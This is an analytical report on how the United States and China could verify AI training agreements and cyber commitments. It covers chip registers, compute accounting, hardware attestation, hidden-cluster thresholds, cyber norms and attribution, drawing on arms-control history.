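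The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian biotechnology organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to send inspectors, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

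Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it gave inspectors too little access to assure other states of compliance, but enough to threaten the security of the state being inspected.

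The chemical industry fits poorly on Vaynman and Volpe's scale. Its plants are also hard to distinguish from weapons factories and serve much of the economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since 1997. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but they say elsewhere that biological weapons have a narrow role too. Their account of the negotiations suggests that inspection was also possible because chemical companies pressed for rules that would protect their trade secrets. Wide civilian use therefore makes inspection harder but does not rule it out.

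### Data centres and cyber operations

A large data centre is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, since it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and heavy cooling. Working out what it is used for is harder, because the same chips may run commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and the building looks the same whichever they are running.

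Cold War inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its neutrons, but a model's weights give off no comparable signal, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy concludes that, because AI has many uses, states are competing over industrial inputs such as chips, talent and energy, a contest arms control was never designed for. This objection applies more to a cap on overall AI strength than to a narrow rule on declaring large training runs, because inspectors could check those declarations without judging every use of a model.

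Cyber operations are harder to inspect than data centres because they need no special building. A military hacker can work on an ordinary computer with the same tools as a security tester. A state would also lose part of its arsenal by revealing it to inspectors. Unlike a tank, which still works after a rival has counted it, an exploit can become worthless once a rival has seen it, because the rival can repair the flaw it uses.

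Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely integrated into both sectors. They instead recommend rules on behaviour whose effects other states can observe without inspecting anyone's systems. Under such rules, however, a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

### Three inspections or seven

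Politics partly determines how much access is enough, as American and Soviet negotiators found in early 1963. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with their talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

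Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random. With three inspections, they have about a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, the chance is about 53%. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both figures. But seismologists could not say whether 27% was enough to deter cheating, or whether 53% was worth the extra opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

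American opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real method of evasion, which was to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects similar arguments over any limit on AI training, with some critics presenting every imaginable trick as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Panda and McKeon likewise warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case.

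### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Suppose a Chinese developer regularly confirms that it has made no undeclared run. American analysts compare these confirmations with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and work out when the company will finish its next model. China notices and reports less. American officials become less sure that China is complying, and opponents of the agreement in Washington demand access to the company's records. China then grows more afraid of spying and restricts access further.

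AI speeds up this cycle because the software that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. The inspected state has to consider what its rival's future systems might learn from records it hands over today. More powerful monitoring tools can therefore reduce the number of arrangements both governments would accept.

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see. The missile sensor of the 1980s met part of this requirement, since it revealed only the answer to one question.

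Daley himself calls it "conjecture" that anyone could do the same for a data centre against a determined foreign government. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, which is far from a working treaty. His cycle is also a prediction from nuclear history, since no state has tried such an agreement on AI. The missile talks went the other way, as a narrower method reduced the fear of spying and made agreement easier. Daley's argument is best taken as a reason to test what a monitoring method leaks as carefully as what it detects.

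### Ways to expose less

One response to this problem is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 Iran deal similarly limited access by site, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, where inspectors could have identified targets for a future attack. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a deal without this exemption, and that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

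Rivals can also build or check the inspection instruments together. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights with agreed cameras and other sensors, and the observed country could examine the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for joint work between rivals, but warns that a partner could plant a backdoor in anything the two sides build together.

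China already has such worries about American chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Nvidia came under criticism in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Beijing would probably trust an instrument only if Chinese engineers helped design it from the start. Scientists took two decades to develop the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI would require much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

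A neutral secretariat could hold the sensitive evidence and tell the other side only whether a state had complied. This would remove the trade-off only if both sides believed that the secretariat would report a violation and that the rival's spies could not get into it. The CIA's penetration of the UN inspections in Iraq gives any government a reason for doubt. Daley proposes a secretariat, governed by both countries, that would receive only narrowly specified records and request managed access if the records looked suspicious.

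The least demanding agreement would let each side train whatever it liked, as long as it declared large runs in advance. Cheating would bring a smaller advantage, so monitoring could be looser. In the earlier invented example, halving both the value of the agreement and the gain from cheating lowers the required detection rate from 37.5% to 25%. Monitors would still have to work quickly, since a warning is of little use once a company has trained the model and someone has copied it.

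Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, similarly recommends a nuclear treaty built around inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. He also says Russia and China have rejected American offers of restraint in several fields, including cyber. Daley accepts that a warning agreement would appeal mainly to rivals who both doubt that a lead would last. A government that expects a brief lead in AI to become permanent would have good reason to keep its next training run secret.

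## How compliance could be checked

Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it starts, and that nobody may deploy the resulting model widely until it has passed agreed tests. Each government would then have four questions about the other. Did the declared chips compute what their owner claims? Does the finished model have the properties its developer claims? Do the known data centres have unexplained capacity? Are there undeclared chips?

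Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in this way. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps, which intercept the data that chips send one another
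3. analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence activities

Each layer would provide largely separate evidence, so one could expose a violation that another had missed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from three policy goals for inspectors: locating AI compute, confirming that nobody is using the declared compute for a large training run, and checking that model evaluation results are authentic. Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to illustrate the available methods, not because a treaty should necessarily pursue them.

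Both frameworks assume that developers' own claims about compliance are not enough. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, makes the same point about existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China, which rely partly on developers' self-reporting.

### Declaring chips and checking the count

Verification would begin with a register of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with detailed rules for one. Within 120 days, each government would report the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above a certain size, and how the chips connect to one another. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would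 stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Inspectors could visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to record any that left. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Chips could also report their location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which prevents another computer from answering in its place. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, so chips would need better protection against tampering.

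Governments could compare the register with production and sales records:

missing chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips declared

Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. This tracking resembles the material balance at a plutonium factory. It helps that only a few companies make the most advanced processors and the fast memory used with them.

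Existing chips are harder to account for. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's at 1% to 2% of that. The difference between 1% and 2% is about 69,000 chips. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The grey market is growing faster than the system for containing it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The two sides would therefore disagree about tens of thousands of chips at the start of an agreement.

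A register limited to the United States and China would also omit chips that their companies rent elsewhere. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can use high-end chips in Southeast Asian data centres whose owners bought them legally. The US Commerce Department announced a rule against this in November 2026. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* gives the expected threshold as about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters and data centre operators would have to investigate who owns their customers. Records of these investigations would help with verification, but the rule is an American export control, and China has no reason to help enforce it.

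Power use provides another check. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. A site that draws much more than its declared chips need may have undeclared ones. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but not the chips inside, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to the six layers.

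### What the declared chips computed

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing. The amount of calculation is

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a full year, they complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷.

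In compute accounting, a method described by Scher and Thiergart, the operator keeps a ledger of what each chip did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the two sides check whether the unexplained time is too short for a prohibited run. At this site, 2% of a year's computation is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the year's computation.

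#### Sealed records and random samples

Inspectors can confirm a ledger entry without seeing the model. During training, the operator saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between saves. The operator gives inspectors a hash of each set of files so that they can detect any later changes. Anthropic also used hashes for the flaws it could not yet describe.

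The inspectors then choose some intervals at random. For each one, the operator loads the saved weights, code and data onto a small cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster repeats the calculation and compares its result with the next saved copy. The inspectors learn only whether the two match, and the cluster then erases the files.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one false entry is approximately

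1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the entries in a site's computing log are false, an inspector who checks 149 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If each entry covers 1,000 chip-hours, repeating the work in all 149 would take 17 chips about a year. The calculation itself would therefore require little computing power, even for a site with 100,000 chips.

Building a cluster that both governments trust is much harder, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Comparing a repeated computation with the original record is also difficult. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently, so the results may not match exactly even when the record is accurate. Inspectors have to allow small differences without accepting a false record. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to deceive inspectors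 who re-run only part of the work.

#### Power meters and network taps

Re-running a sample confirms work recorded in the ledger, but it cannot reveal work the operator left out. To detect omissions, Baker and colleagues propose using analog sensors to measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate the total computation and compare it with the total declared.

An operator could still understate how efficiently its chips ran. Reporting 30% utilisation instead of the true 40% would conceal a quarter of the computation, or almost 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 90-day example. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable estimate of how fast each kind of work should run on a particular cluster and how much power it should use. Researchers have not yet produced an estimate that would remain reliable if a determined state tried to deceive inspectors.

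Network taps provide more detailed evidence. A device on the cables records the data that chips exchange, and a trusted cluster checks whether the declared work would produce that traffic. The recordings could contain valuable secrets, so both governments would have to examine the devices and make sure that only the result left the site.

#### Limits on connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by restricting the network. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but a very slow connection to everything outside the group.

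In ordinary training across several groups, a model with 200 billion weights of two bytes each requires the groups to repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, about 400 gigabytes each time. A group that answers users' questions mainly sends text, which amounts to only 0.4 megabytes a second if it produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the group could still answer questions, but a single exchange of corrections would take more than four days, and a training run can need many thousands of exchanges.

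This method requires no access to the model or its code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only small changes to existing technology. It does not prevent training inside a group, where 128 chips at the speed assumed above could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold but could matter under a stricter rule. Researchers are also learning to train models with less communication between sites, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly.

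#### Chips that report on themselves

With on-chip attestation, a chip checks its software at startup, records what it loads, and signs the record with its secret key. An inspector can use the signed record to confirm that the software matches an agreed version without reading the weights or the users' data. Some of the necessary features are already common because they also protect customers from hackers.

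These features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but only if the chip can be trusted. The owner of a data centre has years of physical access to the hardware, and the other government may suspect the manufacturer of adding a backdoor. Researchers still need a reliable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

A separate secure processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), could do similar work beside an existing AI chip. It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can contact. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

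### Checking the model that people actually use

The example agreement also requires tests before deployment. A developer could submit one model for testing and release another, or change the model afterwards. Scher and Thiergart's third goal, the authenticity of evaluations, addresses this problem.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its contents from the computer's owner. The developer would load the model's weights, the inspectors would load their test, and neither would see what the other had loaded. Both sides would approve the program that runs the test. The environment would release the score with a hash of the weights, which inspectors could later compare with the hash of the deployed model. Comparing hashes would have distinguished the two versions of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested under the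 same name.

Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this technology, though it may not withstand attack by a well-funded state. Tools for similar checks are in development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says such tools could check that a data centre is running a specific model which has passed certain evaluations, and that training uses the agreed code and data.

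These methods can show that inspectors tested the right model, but not that they tested it well.

### How small a hidden site matters

The first goal, locating AI compute, is hardest when a government wants to hide some of its chips. At the same speed and utilisation as before, 2,000 hidden chips could complete 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a site with one-fiftieth as many chips as the large data centre could break the rule.

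The next table gives the approximate number of chips needed to reach three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | In 90 days | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 |

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that intelligence services can probably locate those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, not the results of a search exercise. If they are right, governments have a reasonable chance of detecting a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes a year or less. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would require them to find sites with about 800 chips, which is much less certain, and at 10²⁴ the site could have as few as 80.

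Small sites could also be hard to identify from their power use. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 2,000 chips draw 2.8 megawatts, which could pass for the demand of an ordinary factory, and 80 chips draw only about 110 kilowatts. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed for the same capability, so a site too small to matter at first might matter later.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could hide chips at several sites, with perhaps 5,000 at each, and use them together to train a model. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Intelligence agencies could still look for unusual purchases, construction and power use, and inspectors could ask to visit suspicious sites.

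How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement is for. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group behind a recent proposal for a training pause argue that going well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A project of that size would be hard to conceal. A state that only wanted to match an older frontier model's hacking skills would need far fewer chips. Verification is therefore better suited to preventing a state from secretly moving far ahead than to preventing one that is behind from catching up.

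### Staff who could report a violation

A secret training run needs people as well as chips. Engineers build the cluster, prepare the data and repair the training software when it fails. Any of them might notice that the official records are false.

Baker and colleagues propose programmes through which staff could privately report specific violations to an authorised body. Limiting reports to those violations would protect unrelated company and state secrets. The programmes would also have to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which may have ordered the violation. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would maintain protected channels for reports.

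Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87% if 200 people know and about 18% if 20 do. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families, and the people involved might not understand the whole project.

Interviews could reveal contradictions between people's accounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors would have a manageable number of people to follow. They would still need evidence from other layers of verification, because employees can prepare convincing lies or make honest mistakes.

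### Which methods are ready

The methods that depend on people are the easiest to begin. Most of the technical ones still need work.

| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure start-up and protected computing on some chips | Designs that both governments trust and strong protection against tampering |
| Network taps | Designs and early development | Suitable devices and a reliable way to match traffic with declared work |
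| Analog sensors | Ordinary power meters | Accurate estimates of the calculation behind the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that staff would report a violation ordered by their government |
| Interviews | Precedents in other fields | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies and satellites | Evidence that other countries can check without learning its source |

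Secure clusters for re-running workloads are also missing. Baker and colleagues say they found plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but they add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

The evidence from 2026 is mainly proposals and early tools. Amodo is building software while asking companies and governments which claims to check first. *If you can't trust then verify* explains Cankaya's draft proposal for verification inside a rival's data centre. Even with the narrow leakage tests that Daley cites, this evidence does not show that two hostile governments could verify a large data centre.

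AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could act without waiting for better technology. Inspectors at a data centre could identify the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into more capable AI. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. Scher and Thiergart likewise say physical access can often replace a missing technical method.

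That makes early verification possible, but only if governments accept more access than rivals usually allow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker's earlier study, recommends two preparations that would make this access easier to accept. It says researchers should develop affordable methods for checking hardware that protect secrets. It also says governments should build an incomplete verification system now, with the legal powers and experience to close its gaps quickly once there is political support.

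### Three designs for an agreement

#### A treaty that covers small clusters

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval.

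Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit. With fast, low-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore give inspectors time to detect a prohibited run, unless people secretly combined several small clusters.

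Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 chips, and they admit that finding clusters that small would be challenging. The American rule on foreign data centres has a threshold about 47 times as high. Smugglers reportedly took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, enough for 8,750 clusters of 16. Even if inspectors found most of these clusters, hundreds could remain.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since a chip limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. This might keep the limit effective for longer, but inspectors would then have to judge what scientists were working on as well as how they were using their chips. That would be much more intrusive than asking developers to declare large training runs.

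The treaty gives the United States and China vetoes over the technical body's decisions, and allows sensitive sites to be monitored with less physical access and more automation. Military and intelligence agencies might find this easier to accept. Other members might reasonably ask why their sites should face closer inspection.

#### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing frontier training for about ten years. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which only run finished models. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

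During inference, when a model answers a question, its weights stay fixed. Training also requires the chips to calculate how to change the weights and then store the new values. An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training needs. One version would build an approved model's weights into the circuits.

The design moves much of the inspection from data centres to chip factories, because inspectors would not have to follow every calculation if the chips could not practically train a new model. The supply chain again makes this easier, because ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

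Existing training chips would remain a problem until owners replaced them, so an agreement would still need a register and inspections for several years. Inspectors would also have to confirm that users could not adapt the new chips for training. The researchers say the length of the pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their plan would reduce monitoring in the long run, but it would require both governments to give up much more than a warning agreement would.

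#### A joint research agenda

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and ten colleagues, 2026) takes a more gradual approach. The joint American and Chinese paper, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

Baker and colleagues' six layers fit roughly into these groups. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are forms of oversight, repeating a calculation can help prove a claim about training, and monitoring devices are part of the infrastructure. A government could combine these methods according to the claim it is checking, for example using a site visit to count chips and a trusted execution environment to test a model.

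Shih and colleagues also discuss research and development that both sides could trust, but say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Their paper supports a programme of joint work more directly than it supports an immediate treaty.

The three designs ask for different amounts of restraint.

| | Draft treaty | Inference-only chips | Joint US-Chinese paper |
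|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prevent superintelligence | Pause frontier training for about ten years | Develop ways to verify shared commitments |
| Main thing to check | Chips, training runs and research | Chip production and replacement of old chips | Specific claims chosen by governments |
| Smallest site of concern | Just over 16 H100-equivalents | Depends on the remaining training chips | Depends on the claim |
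| Main difficulty | Finding small clusters and monitoring research | Removing existing chips and preventing adaptation | Agreeing on claims and proving the methods work |

The approach of Shih and colleagues is the most practical starting point for an agreement about declaring large runs. The draft treaty's registers and notices would also be useful, but not its limit of 16 chips. Inference-only chips would make sense only if both governments had already decided to stop frontier training.

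### What inspectors could check in the cyber case

These methods work best for checking the compute that goes into a model, and become less useful the more an agreement covers how people use the model.

| Object of agreement | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Declared chips, their workload and many large hidden sites | Small or dispersed training runs |
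| Models above a capability threshold | Whether the tested and deployed models are the same | Hacking skill that the test failed to reveal |
| Holding and protection of weights | Security at a declared site and unusual transfers | Copies that someone has already taken |
| Access | Which model and filters a data centre runs, and its customer records | False identities and users who share an account |
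| Use against other states | Some activity on monitored servers | Attacks from private or undeclared computers |

A rule on training compute is the easiest to verify, especially if the threshold is high. Governments would learn from it that a more capable hacking model might be coming, but they would need a capability test to find out how capable the model was. A trusted execution environment would let them test a rival's model without taking a copy, which might make such tests more acceptable.

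Inspectors could check whether a developer followed agreed rules for protecting model weights. The network limit described earlier would also help, because at 1 megabyte a second a thief would need more than four days to send out a 400-gigabyte model, which gives monitors time to notice. But the limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

Verifying access rules requires evidence about customers as well as servers. Attestation could confirm that a server was running the approved model with its cyber filters switched on, but not that a customer was a hospital's security team. Inspectors would have to examine identity checks and account records, much as the American rule would require data centre operators to investigate their customers. Those records contain personal and commercial information, so access rules could be politically harder to verify than compute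 rules, even where the technology is simpler.

How a model is used is the hardest thing to check. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to establish whether someone is training a new model than to confirm that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. An attack can also cost far less than the large projects that Baker and colleagues' methods cover. In the AI Security Institute's hardest test, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. If the attacker used an open-weight model on private hardware, the main evidence of who was responsible would come from the victim's network logs and ordinary intelligence and police work.

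## What rules exist between states, and who checks them

A government that used an AI model to shut down another country's hospitals would go against commitments it has already made, even though no treaty mentions such models. States have agreed that international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, applies to computer networks. Over the past 25 years they have also written rules specifically about hacking, and most apply whatever tool the attacker uses. None of the rules gives outsiders a right to inspect a state's cyber forces. The newer agreements on AI are weaker still, and most commit governments only to talk.

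### Norms, export controls and criminal law

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, drew up 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. All UN members reaffirmed them in 2021, according to a commentary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

Under the norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful attacks on other states. They should also try to stop malicious hacking tools from spreading, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. It is unclear whether the norm on hacking tools covers the weights of a general-purpose model that can write exploits, because governments wrote it years before such models existed.

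The UN cyber norms apply to every member state but are not legally binding. In 2026 a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism took over from the temporary UN groups that had discussed them. The forum decides by consensus, so a state accused of breaking a norm can block any finding against it. Governments can report on how they apply the norms, but nobody checks the reports. Many governments have also named an official whom others can contact during an incident.

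An early case showed how little this achieves. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their work, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied involvement, and no UN body was responsible for deciding whether it had broken the norm on critical infrastructure. American officials have since accused China of hiding in the networks of American power and water companies so that it could cause damage in a war. China denies this too. Even if the accusation is right, the intrusions have not broken the norm, because it forbids damage and they have not caused any.

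Export controls are the nearest thing to a non-proliferation rule for hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies should require an export licence. In 2013 they added products for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", code that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take over the machine. Security researchers protested that they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability reporting and incident response.

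Each Wassenaar member decides which export licences to grant and enforces the controls on its own exporters. An exporter who breaks them can go to prison under national law, but a government faces no penalty for approving every application. The controls probably wouldn't cover most frontier models, since they apply to products specially designed for intrusion and exclude software already in the public domain. Both limits would exclude an open-weight model.

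Two cybercrime conventions create legally binding duties. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has about 80 parties, including the United States but not China or Russia. Its members must make it a crime to break into computers, or to supply hacking tools for that purpose, and must help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention exempts authorised security testing. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second convention, which Russia had proposed. It takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. China and Russia signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies object that its broad rules on sharing evidence could help governments pursue critics and honest security researchers.

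Under either convention, someone who used Mythos to steal from a bank would be treated like any other criminal. The parties to the Budapest Convention review one another's laws through a committee, which can criticise a government but cannot punish it. Both conventions fail when the hacker works for the state that would have to prosecute.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, covers companies that sell hacking tools and services, such as spyware makers. In 2025, more than 20 states backed its code of practice, committing to regulate these companies and to use such tools only lawfully and under supervision. Neither China nor Russia has joined, and no one verifies compliance. A frontier model without its cyber filters can do some of what spyware companies sell, but the drafters had specialist vendors in mind, not developers of general-purpose models.

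### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The best test of a cyber rule without inspectors is the agreement Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in Washington in September 2015. They promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, with no inspections and no stated penalty for breaking it.

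The 2015 agreement between the United States and China covered only cyber theft with a commercial purpose, not ordinary espionage. It would not have covered the theft of US government personnel files on more than 21 million people, which the United States had discovered earlier that year. Other cases were hard to classify. If a Chinese military unit copied the design of an American jet engine, both the air force and a state-owned manufacturer could use it, and the stolen file would not show whether the theft had a commercial purpose.

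Private security companies did much of the checking. One of them, FireEye, studied 72 hacking groups it believed worked from China. It counted 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The figures cover only networks FireEye could observe, but American officials also noticed a decline.

The fall in Chinese hacking had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the promise cannot explain all of it. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies, and in the summer of 2015 newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for officers to steal secrets and sell them on the side. Some of the apparent fall may only mean that the hackers hid better, as work moved from the army to the more careful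 Ministry of State Security. The security firm CrowdStrike reported Chinese attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the agreement.

These explanations can all be partly true. The threat of sanctions probably helped produce both the agreement and the restraint, and the agreement defined what each side had promised. The restraint didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries, through the firms that managed their computers. China denied the accusation. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on about half of its imports from China, so China had less to gain by avoiding further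 punishment.

The agreement is modest evidence that a rule without inspectors can restrain a rival for a year or two, provided victims can detect violations and are ready to punish them. It offers less support for limits on AI training, because a secret training run leaves no traces in the networks of the country it threatens, whereas a company whose trade secrets are stolen can find traces of the thief in its own network.

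### Why attribution takes the place of inspection

Arms inspectors look for weapons before anyone uses them. Cyber weapons are too hard to inspect that way, so states instead try to work out who was responsible after an attack, a process called attribution.

Investigators start by comparing the intruder's code with code from earlier attacks, tracing the servers that sent commands, and noting the hours when the intruder worked. None of this evidence is conclusive, because an attacker can imitate someone else. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues pointing to North Korea, but Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

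The best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack often comes from spying on the attackers. Dutch newspapers reported that in 2014 the country's intelligence service broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera outside their office. A government with such a source can be almost certain who was responsible. But it would lose the source if it published the proof, so other countries often have to accept its claim without seeing the evidence.

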